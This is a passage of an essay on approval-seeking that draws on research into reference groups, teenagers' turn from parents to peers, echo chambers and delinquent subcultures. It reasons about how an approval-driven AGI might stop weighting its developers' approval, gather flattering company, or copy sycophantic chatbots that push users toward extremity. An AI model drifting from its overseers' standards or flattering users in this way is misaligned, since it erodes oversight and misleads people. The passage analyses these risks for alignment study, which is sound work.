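The psychologist Muzafer Sherif warned in 1953 that "reference group" was becoming a "magic term" that explained everything about how groups relate to each other. Hyman agreed that researchers too often claimed a group had influenced someone without evidence. He thought they had no excuse, because they could ask people which groups mattered to them and what they thought those groups believed. Newcomb did interview his students about their relation to the college, so his explanation isn't simply circular. An experiment that changed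 people's reference groups would be more convincing, but early attempts were disappointing. Newcomb and W. W. Charters reminded people of a group they belonged to and found some effect on their attitudes, but later research cast doubt on it, and nobody knew whether such effects lasted.

People may also have limited choice over their reference groups. *Choosing or Inheriting the Joneses* (Ramos, Leites and colleagues, 2022) found that reference groups for income in Uruguay were largely passed down from one generation to the next, and that people used different groups in different contexts. The study covers one country and one kind of comparison, so it doesn't show how people come to want a particular person's approval. But it suggests that, for income at least, *q* may be well below 1. Falk and Knell allow for this by including the imposed standard, but they don't estimate how large a part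 it plays.

### What would carry over to an AGI

Falk and Knell's model is about comparison, but something similar should hold for approval, because a strict judge's approval is harder to get, just as a high standard is harder to reach. An agent, human or not, that finds approval rewarding and has some influence over whose approval counts has a reason to prefer judges who are easily pleased, and needs some other reason to accept strict ones. People often have one, since a demanding teacher can help them become the pianist they want to be. An AGI would have one too if it wanted something that strict judges could help it get, such as finding out where it was wrong. If it wanted only approval, it would be like the students with δ at 0.

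But the difficulty of changing company also protects humans. A Bennington student who cared only about her family's approval still had to eat dinner with liberals for years. People who leave a circle of friends can lose a job or a marriage, and they can get to know only a limited number of new people. An AGI that talked to millions of people might be able to shift its attention from one to another with almost no effort or loss, which would put its *q* close to 1.

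Falk and Knell consider how people decide whether to emigrate. Moving to a richer country often means a higher wage but a lower place in society, which puts some people off. A migrant who is completely free to choose whom she compares herself with (*q* = 1) can ignore her richer neighbours, so she moves whenever the wage is higher. An AGI with the same freedom could do something that appalled most of the people it knew and then care only about the opinions of the few who didn't mind. Its designers might be able to lower *q* by fixing whose approval counts before the AGI starts learning. The AGI would then have less choice than almost any human has, and the outcome would depend on whether the designers had picked the right people and could make that choice last.

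Festinger's principle might also apply to an AGI. Any mind learns little by comparing itself with someone far less able, so a very capable AGI might measure its abilities against other AI systems instead of people. It could do this without wanting those systems' approval, just as chess players measure themselves against computers without wanting the computers to like them.

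## How adolescents shift from parents' approval to peers'

The Bennington students began to care about new people after moving to a new place. Most people go through a similar change in their early teens while still living at home with their parents. A girl who at ten was proud of the jumper her grandmother knitted may refuse to wear it at thirteen, and she probably never decided that her classmates' opinions would count for more. Psychologists have studied this change in detail, although few of their experiments measure the wish for approval directly.

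### Mothers' voices and strangers' voices

Abrams, Mistry and colleagues (2022), in *A Neurodevelopmental Shift in Reward Circuitry from Mother's to Nonfamilial Voices*, scanned the brains of 24 children aged 7 to 12 and 22 adolescents aged 13 to 16. During the scans, the participants heard their own mothers and two women they didn't know say the same nonsense words, such as "keebudieshawlt". Each recording lasted less than a second. Their only task was to press a button when they heard a cat meow.

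In the younger children, the mother's voice produced more activity than strangers' voices in two brain regions: the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the reward system, and a region of the prefrontal cortex that helps people judge how much others matter to them. In the older adolescents, strangers' voices produced more activity in both. The trend lines crossed at 13.8 years in the nucleus accumbens and 13.5 in the prefrontal region.

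When the researchers compared each voice with household noises such as a running dishwasher, they found that these two regions' response to strangers rose with age, while their response to the mother did not change. Stanford Medicine's (2022) announcement told parents that teenagers' brains no longer register their voices as they used to, which makes it sound as if the response to mothers had weakened.

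A parent can lose influence in the same way without mattering any less. Suppose a girl's mother loves her singing in the church choir (+1) and her best friend finds it embarrassing (−1). At ten, her mother has weight 3 and her friend has weight 1, so the choir brings her 3 − 1, or 2. At fourteen, her friend's weight has risen to 4. Her mother's weight and both opinions are the same as before, but the choir now brings her 3 − 4, or −1, and she wants to quit. (The numbers are invented.)

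The scans are only indirect evidence for a story like this. Abrams and colleagues compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up. The strangers were grown women, not classmates, and they weren't expressing approval. A mother's voice is also more familiar than a stranger's, so the teenagers' brains might have been responding to novelty rather than to people outside the family.

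In July 2026 the same laboratory published a second study, with 40 typically developing and 39 autistic participants aged 7 to 17. *Brains of teens with autism 'tune in' less to unfamiliar voices* (Digitale, 2026) reports that typical teenagers again tuned in more to unfamiliar voices than to their mothers', though they still found their mothers' voices highly rewarding. Autistic teenagers did the opposite, especially those with the most severe social difficulties. The typical group's results fit the earlier study, but a replication by a different laboratory would be more convincing.

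### Going along with other teenagers

If teenagers want their friends' approval more than children do, they might find it harder to stand up to those friends. Steinberg and Monahan (2007) tested this in *Age Differences in Resistance to Peer Influence* by pooling answers from 3,676 people aged 10 to 30. Each person read ten pairs of statements and chose the one in each pair that described them better. One pair, for example, contrasted people who go along with their friends to keep them happy with people who refuse. Scores ran from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more resistance.

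Resistance to peer influence barely changed between ages 10 and 14. It then rose from an average of 2.91 at 14 to 3.23 at 18, about 0.6 standard deviations, and levelled off. Steinberg and Monahan also questioned 1,354 young offenders every six months for three years and found a similar rise that slowed around 20. Earlier studies had suggested that susceptibility to peers peaks at about 14, but most had asked about misbehaviour such as shoplifting, which is itself most common in the mid-teens.

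These results don't fit neatly with a sudden turn to peers at 13, because resistance didn't fall as children approached that age. This may be because the questionnaire measures whether people go along with their friends, and someone can care a lot about her friends' opinions and still say no to them. Among the offenders, those with lower resistance were more likely to say they worried about what others thought of them, but the correlation was only 0.14.

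Experiments avoid relying on self-reports. In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with two others their own age. Having company doubled risky behaviour among 13- to 16-year-olds and raised it by half among 18- to 22-year-olds, but made no difference to adults of 24 and over.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Combined Effects of Social Exclusion and Social Rank Feedback on Risky Decision-Making* concludes that the evidence as a whole supports the effect, but teenagers in the *Explore with Me* experiment took fewer risks when a peer was watching. This may be partly because peers don't all approve of the same things. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* reviews studies in which teenagers drove more dangerously only if they thought their passengers expected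 it.

A randomised trial, *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers*, tested this more directly. The researchers made teenagers feel left out, then had each of them drive in a simulator with a passenger who was secretly working for the experiment and either seemed comfortable with risk or stayed passive. The teenagers generally drove more riskily with the passenger who seemed comfortable with risk. They also identified more with that passenger and thought he or she approved more of risky driving, as we would expect if they were trying to win the passenger's approval.

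### Whose judgment sways a thirteen-year-old

None of this directly compares teenagers' influence with adults'. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, made that comparison with 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London. The visitors rated the risk of activities such as crossing the road on a red light. They then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or adults, but that a computer had picked at random, and rated the activity again.

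| Age | Number of people | How far they moved toward the other rating | Who moved them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 106 | 33% | Adults |
| 12–14 | 68 | 27% | Teenagers |
| 15–18 | 52 | 18% | No clear difference |
| 19–25 | 136 | 12% | Adults |
| 26–59 | 201 | 7% | Adults (borderline) |

Children were the easiest to influence, and only the 12- to 14-year-olds followed teenagers more than adults. The difference was small, with this group moving about 29% of the way toward teenagers' ratings and 25% of the way toward adults', based on the study's rounded coefficients. A follow-up, *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception*, again found that teenagers influenced younger participants more than they influenced older ones. After a correction for the number of comparisons, this held for children but not for young adolescents.

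The participants also couldn't win approval from the people whose ratings they saw, since they would never meet them. Knoll and colleagues speculate that the young adolescents wanted to fit in with people their own age. It is equally possible that they thought other teenagers knew more about the risks teenagers face.

### Why the shift happens

Some researchers think that brain development drives the change. Puberty changes hormone levels and remodels the brain's reward system, which might make people outside the family more exciting. *Long-Term Impacts of Post-weaning Social Isolation on Nucleus Accumbens Function* describes similar social changes in adolescent rodents, which gives this view some support because schooling can't explain the changes in rodents.

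Teenagers may also just spend more time with each other. *Peer Influence*, an encyclopedia article, reports that European-American children spend about 40% of their day with peers when they are seven to eleven years old, and more than half of it by high school. In Byrnes's theory, a teenager's brain would then get more practice at predicting what peers will think. Peers' opinions would also matter more, since classmates can make every school day miserable.

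The psychologist Judith Rich Harris proposed a different explanation, group socialisation theory, in 1995. She argued that children learn separately how to behave at home and elsewhere. Outside the home they take on the standards of the group they see themselves as belonging to, usually other children of about their age. For example, the children of immigrants generally end up with the accent of their schoolmates, not their parents. On this theory the turn to peers begins long before the teens. A child can be lonely and picked on and still talk and dress like her classmates, because they are her reference group even if none of them approves of her. Harris's broader claim, that parents have little lasting effect on their children's personalities, is still controversial.

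All three explanations could be partly right, but they make different predictions. If brain development is the main cause, then of two twelve-year-olds in the same class, the one further into puberty should turn to peers first. If time is the main cause, a home-schooled child who rarely meets other children should turn to them late, however far into puberty he is. If Harris is right, a girl who changes schools should adopt her new classmates' standards once she thinks of herself as one of them, even if they ignore her.

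Testing these predictions would require following the same children for years and recording their puberty, who they spend time with, the groups they identify with, and how they react to praise from particular people. The 2026 voice study didn't measure its participants' social lives, so the researchers couldn't tell whether autistic teenagers responded less to strangers because they had met fewer of them or because their brains had developed differently, according to *In Reversal of Typical Development Pattern in Adolescence* (2026), a summary from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation.

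In *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, boys further into puberty were less easily influenced by other teenagers than less developed boys of the same age, but this wasn't true of girls. This suggests that puberty affects how open boys are to influence, though not whose influence they prefer. In *Cultural Values Influence the Developmental Trajectory of Resistance to Social Influence*, Pei, Kranzler and Falk (2024) also link culture to how resistance to social influence develops, which suggests that a biological timetable doesn't explain everything.

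### What parents still influence

Teenagers still listen to their parents. Knoll and colleagues cite an early study in which older children followed their parents less and their peers more when the two gave conflicting advice. But they also cite research showing that adolescents rely on their parents' advice particularly for decisions that affect their future, such as where to go to college. Parents' values can also last, as they did for the Bennington students who kept their families' politics despite their classmates' influence.

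Peers have a clearer influence on behaviors like drinking, but this influence is hard to measure because teenagers who drink also choose friends who drink. *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior* combines studies that used statistical models to separate peer influence from the choice of friends. The most consistent estimate of peer influence was equivalent to 0.25 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Two other ways of measuring it gave larger but much less certain results.

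So giving each approver a single weight is too simple. The girl who left the choir might give her friend's opinion four times the weight of her mother's when she buys clothes, and do the reverse when she chooses a university. She might also give different friends different weights. *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers* describes mixed evidence on whether popular classmates or close friends matter more at different ages.

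This makes the shift harder to notice. A father who still hears his daughter's worries about exams may assume that his opinion matters to her as much as ever, and not know that she has started smoking to impress her friends. Similarly, the developers of an AGI might check that it still wanted their approval for its scientific work and miss that it had begun to seek others' approval for how it treated people.

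### Training an AGI with its first approvers

Children want their parents' approval first, but they later come to care more about what their classmates think of some things, even if those classmates are a delinquent gang. This shift doesn't require a new drive, because the same desire for approval can respond to different people. Something similar could happen if a company trains an AGI to want the approval of fifty employees and then releases it to the public. The early training doesn't by itself ensure that the AGI will keep wanting those employees' approval most.

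The human evidence doesn't prove that the drive for approval stays the same. In the 2022 scans, brain regions involved in attention responded more strongly to every voice as participants got older, including their mothers', so teenagers may become more sensitive to people in general. But if everyone's approval came to matter more by the same proportion, a friend's would never overtake a mother's.

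Byrnes has remarked that programmers, unlike parents, could pick whom an AGI admires. Whether their choice would last may depend on which explanation of adolescence is right. If the cause is puberty, programmers needn't build anything like it into an AGI. If the cause is time spent with new people, an AGI that talked to millions of them could change whom it admires more readily than a teenager does. If Harris is right, whose standards the AGI keeps depends largely on which group it thinks it belongs to. An AGI that saw itself as one of the fifty employees might keep their standards long after it stopped working with them, but one that saw itself as a different kind of being might never have adopted those standards.

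## Seeking agreeable company: selective exposure, homophily and echo chambers

A teenager who cares less about her parents' opinions still has to find friends, and she will probably get on best with people who already agree with her. Adults do the same. An approval-driven AGI that chose its company this way might end up among people who like whatever it does, without planning to. Researchers have studied the human habit mostly through politics and news, and they disagree about how strong it is.

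### Four ways to hear mostly agreement

Suppose Martin wants his town to ban cars from the centre. He reads articles arguing that such bans work and skips the ones arguing that they ruin shops. Psychologists call this selective exposure, a preference for information that fits what a person already thinks. Most of his friends are keen cyclists like him. This is homophily, the tendency of friends to be similar.

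Martin may therefore never have heard from the plumber who needs a van to do his job. He would then be in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls an epistemic bubble, a network that leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. A chat with the plumber might be enough to burst it. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose shared beliefs include reasons to trust its members much more than anybody else. In an echo chamber, Martin would have heard the plumber's complaint but would assume that the car industry was paying the plumber.

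Meeting outsiders can make an echo chamber stronger. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control all outsiders and will make them call the group a cult. When an outsider does call it a cult, the leader's prediction has come true, so his followers trust him more.

Nguyen writes about whom people believe, which isn't quite the same as whose approval they want. Plenty of people think their father is wrong about politics and still want him to be proud of them. But the two kinds of isolation would affect an approval-driven agent differently. If Martin has never met the plumber, the plumber's disapproval could still hurt once they met, but if he has learned to see van drivers as enemies, it might even please him. Developers could introduce an AGI in a bubble to more people, but that wouldn't help much if it had already stopped caring what they thought.

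Nguyen also describes how people inside bubbles give too much weight to agreement. Someone who picks advisers because they share his belief in the Paleo diet shouldn't be impressed that they all recommend it. The way he picked them guarantees their agreement, even if each of them reached that opinion independently. Similarly, if an AGI spends its time with people because they like its work, their praise is poor evidence that the work is good. A reward function that simply adds up approval would still count that praise in full.

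### How strongly people prefer agreement

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants give their opinion on something like abortion and then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support their view. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies of this general kind, with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred agreeable information by 0.36 standard deviations, which Hart and colleagues call a moderate effect. The odds of choosing agreeable information were 1.92 times the odds of choosing the other kind, so someone picking one of two articles would choose the agreeable one about 66% of the time. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people are willing to look at the other side about one time in three.

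The average hides a lot of variation. In this table, positive numbers mean a preference for agreeable information and negative numbers a preference for opposing information:

| Situation | Preference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 |
| Issue not tied to their values | 0.24 |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 |
| People unsure of their view | 0.45 |
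| People confident in their view | 0.23 |
| Agreeable information more useful for the task | 0.54 |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 |

People who were unsure of their views avoided opposing information more than confident people did, presumably because it threatened them more. But when people needed opposing information, such as to prepare for a debate, they preferred it by about two to one, though that result comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis. Hart and colleagues had expected people to be more open-minded about issues that could affect their own lives, such as whether smoking causes cancer, but found no clear difference.

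An AGI that needed to get something right might seek out its critics for the same reason the debater does. But it could use their arguments, like an expert's advice, without wanting their approval.

People may also become more selective when they have more to choose from. In a 2008 experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, participants choosing from two pieces of information leaned toward the opposing one (−0.39), while those choosing from ten leaned toward the agreeable ones (0.46). Three more experiments by the same team found a difference in the same direction, though its size varied widely. The pattern also appeared weakly across Hart and colleagues' whole meta-analysis, which includes the 2008 experiment. Hart and colleagues suggest that a long list may overload people, so they fall back on rules of thumb like "if I disagree with it, it's probably unreliable". If that is the reason,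 an AGI that could easily read everything on the list might not have the problem.

Most of these participants were university students choosing articles in a laboratory, so the results are weak evidence of how people choose whom to spend years with. Everyday life may be more one-sided than the laboratory for reasons other than people's choices. In a 1965 review, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears concluded that people mostly see agreeable information because their surroundings supply it. Martin, for example, gets his cycling club's newsletter every month without ever having had to choose it over anything else.

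### Choosing similar friends or just meeting them

Friendship raises the same problem. Cyclists may befriend other cyclists because they prefer their company, or because they keep meeting them at the bike shop. Sociologists call the first case "choice homophily" and the second "induced homophily."

Gueorgi Kossinets and Duncan Watts tried to separate the two in *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (2009), using records of contacts between members of a large university over time. Similar people were more likely than average to start a relationship with each other. But people mostly met through mutual acquaintances or shared activities, so they were choosing from a pool that was already similar to them. Kossinets and Watts concluded that a modest preference can grow into a strong pattern this way. For example, Martin picks cyclists as friends, they introduce him to other cyclists,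 and after a few years he hardly knows anyone who drives.

An experiment can remove the effect of who meets whom. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created accounts that appeared to belong to Democrats or Republicans and had them follow 842 Twitter users, pairing accounts with users at random with respect to party. Users were about three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their politics. This is good evidence that people choose similar company when they meet both kinds by chance. But following a stranger back takes one click, and people may care less about politics when they choose a flatmate.

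*Social ecology of similarity* (Bahns, Pickett and Crandall, 2012) compared pairs of friends at a large American state university with pairs at much smaller colleges. Students at the large university had a wider and more varied choice of friends, but friends there were more alike in their attitudes and habits. A student who loves chess and hates parties can find someone like himself among 25,000 people, while at a college of 500 he may have to befriend someone less similar. The students weren't assigned to their colleges at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, this is what we would expect if most people mildly prefer similar friends but can't always find them in small communities.

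### Are people really in echo chambers?

Some studies of social media find strong segregation. *Dealing with digital misinformation* uses the likes, comments and shares of Italian and American Facebook users to argue that echo chambers exist on the platform. *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers* finds that, among people who follow either science pages or conspiracy pages, more active users have a larger share of friends who like the same kind of content. But people who regularly like conspiracy posts aren't typical, and likes don't show what a user saw and ignored.

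In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues could measure what people saw in their feeds because some of the team worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication. In the summer of 2020, the typical American user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. The rest came from sources without a clear leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side. Most of these posts weren't about politics, since political content made up about 7% of a typical feed.

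The team then ran an experiment for three months around the 2020 presidential election. They pushed down posts from like-minded sources, including posts about babies and holidays, in the feeds of some of the 23,377 volunteers. These sources' share of the feed fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no changes in eight political attitudes, such as how extreme people's views were and how much they disliked the other party, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

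This is strong evidence that three months of a somewhat more mixed feed doesn't change adults' politics much. But most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from politically neutral sources, not from opponents. Participants also kept their old friends, and they were more likely than before to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. They may have been compensating for the loss, or Facebook may have let through only the most appealing posts. Nobody measured whose approval participants wanted. The figures on what people see are more useful for that question. They show that ordinary users' company leans toward their own side but is rarely uniform.

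These findings seem to conflict partly because researchers are measuring different things. In *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2024) examined 129 studies and counted 69 as supporting the existence of echo chambers and 25 as finding little or no support. Most of the rest had mixed results. The results depended heavily on how researchers defined and looked for echo chambers. Those who mapped who interacts with whom tended to find them, while those who asked people about all the media they used tended not to. An earlier review by Terren and Borge (2021), *Echo chambers on social media*, had found a similar split between studies based on digital records and studies based on people's own reports. Both kinds of study can be right about the same person. Martin might talk about bicycles all day with people who agree with him and watch the same evening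 news as everyone else.

Nguyen also objects to studies that claim to debunk echo chambers. Many of them show that liberals and conservatives visit the same websites. That is evidence against bubbles, but people in an echo chamber can regularly read the other side's newspapers without believing them. To find an echo chamber in his sense, researchers would have to measure how much people trust what they read.

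### Two newer experiments with feeds

Later experiments that changed feeds in other ways did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility toward the other party or contempt for democracy, then showed users more or fewer of them. After ten days during the 2024 election campaign, the 1,256 participants' feelings toward the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, warmer if they saw fewer of these posts and colder if they saw more.

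That change is small and may not last. But Nyhan and colleagues removed like-minded posts whether or not they were hostile, and found no effect. The comparison suggests that agreeable company matters less than what it teaches people to think of outsiders, which is how Nguyen distinguishes a bubble from an echo chamber. The platforms, years and measurements also differed, so the comparison isn't clean.

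Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a feed can also change whom people choose to follow. In 2023 they randomly assigned X users to see either posts picked by the platform's algorithm or the latest posts from accounts they followed. People who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks became more conservative on some issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had already led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

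So a temporary influence can have a lasting effect if people use the time to make new connections. Something similar could happen to an AGI that spent its first month of public use talking mainly to enthusiasts. If it came to value their approval, a more balanced set of users in the second month might not undo the change.

### Clusters without a clever algorithm

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested whether echo chambers can form without the algorithms people often blame for them, which show users whatever keeps them clicking. The study simulated a platform whose users were all language-model agents, each with a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The agents could write posts, repost each other's posts and follow each other, and the platform had no sophisticated system for recommending content.

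The agents still sorted themselves into partisan clusters. A few accounts attracted most of the followers and reposts, and more partisan voices got somewhat more attention. Larooij and Törnberg tried six remedies, such as showing posts in chronological order and hiding follower counts. The improvements were modest, and some remedies made another problem worse. Chronological order, for instance, spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content a greater advantage.

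A simulation like this can show that simple rules are enough to produce clusters among these agents, but not that the same rules explain why people cluster. Language models learn from human writing, including arguments on social media and complaints about echo chambers. A model told to play a Republican from Ohio may follow other Republicans because that is what the character would do in a story. Researchers could test this by giving the agents only non-political traits, such as a taste for opera or fishing, and seeing whether they still split into groups.

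The simulated agents weren't trying to win approval either. They had no reward that rose when another agent liked a post, so we can't infer from their clustering how a machine with a drive for approval would behave.

### Company that never gets offended

People can now also choose a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with language models. Some chatbots validated whatever the person thought, and others challenged it. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and preferred to use them again. After a short conversation with one, they also held more extreme views and were more certain of them.

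Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as very biased. This resembles, on a small scale, the distrust in Nguyen's echo chambers, although nobody had taught participants to distrust the disagreeable chatbots. But a chatbot that contradicts everything you say is tiresome, and people might have been happy with one that disagreed only when it had a good reason.

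People can also stop using a chatbot without hurting a friend or losing a friend's practical help, so they are about as free to change companions as an AGI with millions of users might be.

### When choosing is free

Most people, like the conservative students at Bennington, live among others who partly disagree with them, but this may be because they can't easily avoid it. We therefore can't tell from the human evidence whether an agent that could choose all its company would avoid everyone who disagreed with it, though the evidence does give us some idea of what the answer would depend on.

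How the agent meets people could matter more than how strongly it prefers agreement. Suppose half the public likes an AGI's work, and the AGI favours those people by the same odds of 1.92 that Hart and colleagues found for articles. If it always draws new contacts from the whole public, about 66% of them will be admirers, however long this goes on. But suppose it meets each new batch of people through the previous batch, and people's acquaintances are as likely to admire it as they are. Then the odds multiply each time:

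| Batch of contacts | Drawn from the public | Met through earlier contacts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 66% admirers | 66% admirers |
| Second | 66% | 79% |
| Third | 66% | 88% |
| Fourth | 66% | 93% |

This is only an illustration, and real acquaintances are less alike than that. But it shows how developers could slow the drift without changing what the AGI wants, by randomly choosing some of the people it talks to.

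That would work less well if the AGI could choose which of those people to listen to. Even a weak preference can decide every choice if nothing weighs against it. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may drink tea every day if they cost the same. Hart and colleagues measured how often people chose agreeable information, but people's choices can also vary with whether they are tired, curious or in a hurry that day. A more consistent agent with an equally mild preference might choose agreeable information every time.

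But an AGI might not have this preference, or it might find its critics useful, as the debaters did. An AGI trying to cure a disease would have a reason to listen to a biologist who thinks its theory is nonsense, because flattery has no effect on whether the drug works.

It would have a weaker reason in areas where nothing tests the theory. Nguyen points out that there may be no independent way to check who is an expert on morality or art, and that people can build an echo chamber in these areas in good faith. If my taste in paintings is bad, I will pick critics who share it, and they will tell me it's good. An AGI that used its own moral judgment to choose its moral advisers could make the same mistake, even if it sincerely wanted them to correct that judgment.

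## Groups that award status for what the wider society condemns

Some groups admire their members for things that nearly everyone else condemns, such as stealing or fighting, though most people who look for agreeable company still share most of their society's standards. If people form these groups partly to escape disapproval, an AGI that wanted approval might have a reason to form one too.

### A test that the boys can pass

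The American sociologist Albert Cohen asked in *Delinquent Boys* (1955) why gangs in poor parts of American cities maintained a way of life in which boys earned respect by breaking rules. He assumed that people look for solutions to their problems that those they depend on will accept. If their own group won't accept any, they are more likely to "shop around" for a different group than to act alone.

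The boys' problem was status, meaning other people's respect. Cohen thought American boys compared themselves with all other boys their age, rich or poor, and that middle-class people judged them all by middle-class standards. Working-class boys usually had less training in meeting those standards, so they were more likely to have low status. Low status would bother only boys who cared what their teachers thought, but Cohen believed that many did.

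Such a boy may meet others in the same position. If he announced that school is for idiots, they might laugh at him, so he makes a small joke about the teacher, which he can take back if nobody smiles. Cohen calls moves like this "exploratory gestures". If the others smile, one of them goes a bit further, and eventually they arrive at a new standard that nobody planned and by which they all do well.

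This takes several people because a boy can't give himself status. Cohen writes that the answer has to be "a group and not a private solution". Suppose Danny has two friends, each with weight 2, and a teacher who starts with weight 3 (all the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Each friend's approval | Teacher's approval | Teacher's weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danny does badly at school | −0.2 | −0.6 | 3 | −2.6 |
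| He privately decides that insulting teachers is admirable | −0.2 | −0.6 | 3 | −2.6 |
| His friends agree, and he starts doing it | +0.8 | −1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| The boys decide that her opinion is worthless | +0.8 | −1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| They start to see her as an enemy | +0.8 | −1 | −1 | 4.2 |

The last two rows correspond to a later step in Cohen's theory. Boys who win respect inside the gang lose it outside, so they protect themselves by despising outsiders. They may even admire an act because outsiders hate it. Cohen thought this was why the gang reversed middle-class standards instead of just relaxing them. Despising school lets a boy look down on the star pupil, whereas caring a little less about it would still leave him the worse student.

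The second row might not hold for an approval-driven AGI. Other people have to grant status, but Approval Reward can also respond to imagined approval, so Danny might find it rewarding to picture a gang that would admire him.

### Anti-school boys in two English schools

Colin Lacey and David Hargreaves, both from Manchester University, saw something like this in the 1960s, as Hillyard recounts in *Ethnography's capacity to contribute to the cumulation of theory*. At the time, English children took an exam at eleven. Those who passed went to grammar schools, and most of the others went to secondary moderns. Lacey studied a boys' grammar school and Hargreaves a boys' secondary modern. Both taught at the schools they studied, observed lessons and gave the boys questionnaires.

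The boys arrived at the grammar school with similar attitudes and records of success. The school then ranked them, and teachers began to treat each boy according to his reputation. Over four years, the boys split into a group that accepted the school's values and a group that rejected them.

Hargreaves concentrated on boys of 14 and 15, whom the school had sorted by ability into classes called streams. The high streams mostly supported the school and the low streams mostly opposed it. The timetable kept them apart even for games and woodwork. The school also kept many low-stream boys out of the leaving exam, which protected its results but left those boys with little to gain by working. When Hargreaves suggested that a keen swimmer called Derek join the school team, Derek replied, "I wouldn't swim for this bloody school".

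Lacey's study is better evidence than Hargreaves's that ranking changes attitudes, because the boys Lacey studied started out alike. At Hargreaves's school, a boy's attitude affected which stream he was in, so some boys may have ended up in the bottom stream because they already hated school. Neither study included a similar school that didn't rank its pupils.

Later research suggests that this split can form without streaming. In the 1970s Stephen Ball studied a comprehensive school, which took children of all abilities, as it replaced ability bands with mixed classes. He found a similar split inside each mixed class. John Abraham found in 1986 that pupils in the middle sets of another comprehensive tended to choose friends from higher sets if they liked school and from lower sets if they didn't, much as Cohen's idea of shopping around would predict. But Lacey supervised both Ball's and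 Abraham's doctoral research, so these aren't fully independent tests.

Peter Woods, another sociologist of education, objects that theories of this kind separate a subculture too sharply from the culture around it. A boy can despise his maths teacher but still work hard in metalwork and want his mother to be proud of his school report.

### Excuses instead of a new standard

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, doubted that delinquents had rejected ordinary standards. Delinquents who thought stealing was right should have felt like martyrs when caught, but many seemed ashamed. They often admired honest people. They had rules about whom they could rob, such as not stealing from friends, which made little sense if they considered stealing a virtue. They also lived among parents and teachers who condemned what they did. Some of this evidence came from the impressions of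 people who worked with young offenders, and Sykes and Matza advised caution about it.

They proposed that delinquents accept the usual rules but learn excuses for breaking them, often before they commit the offence. They described five kinds. The examples here are of a boy who robs a shop, and the last column translates each excuse into the terms of the approval formula, which Sykes and Matza didn't use:

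| Technique | What the boy might think | What changes in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | My upbringing made me do it | He expects people to blame him less |
| Denial of injury | The shop can afford it | He expects people to mind less |
| Denial of the victim | The owner is a crook | The owner's disapproval loses its weight, or becomes pleasant |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The police are corrupt | The weight of the police falls |
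| Appeal to higher loyalties | My friends needed me | His friends outweigh everyone else |

In *Research in Delinquent Subcultures* (1958), Cohen and Short replied that they did not dispute most of this. Cohen had already argued that delinquent boys attacked respectable standards so fiercely because they still half believed in them. Cohen and Short added that forming a subculture is probably the most powerful way to silence a guilty conscience, because other people keep telling you that you are right. They also mentioned gang members who were afraid of fights, and were often relieved when the police prevented one, but had to look tough in front of each other.

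So the two sides agree on more than they first seem to, but they differ on whether the boys have adopted a new standard or only suspended the old one. That affects what we should expect when a boy loses touch with his gang. If he has only been making excuses, his parents' disapproval should start to hurt again. Cohen and Short report that most boys in the most common kind of delinquent subculture seem to drop out or taper off after 16 or 17. This fits the idea that they were only making excuses, but many of them may just have found jobs or girlfriends.

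### Does delinquency make boys feel better?

The sociologist Howard Kaplan turned a similar theory into testable predictions. Tzeng and Yi describe two of them in *The Nonlinear Effects of Self-Esteem on Adolescent Delinquency*. Teenagers who think badly of themselves should be more likely to become delinquent, and delinquency should then raise their self-esteem.

Rosenberg, Rosenberg and Rosenberg (1978), in *Self-Esteem and Delinquency*, used interviews with 2,213 boys at 87 American high schools in 1966, and with 1,886 of them again two years later. They concluded that self-esteem affected delinquency more than the reverse. The criminologist Joan McCord objected that an unhappy family could cause both low self-esteem and delinquency. The Rosenbergs replied that their method excluded such outside causes, but it only compared the strength of correlations over time, so a bad home could still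 have lowered a boy's self-esteem first and got him into trouble later.

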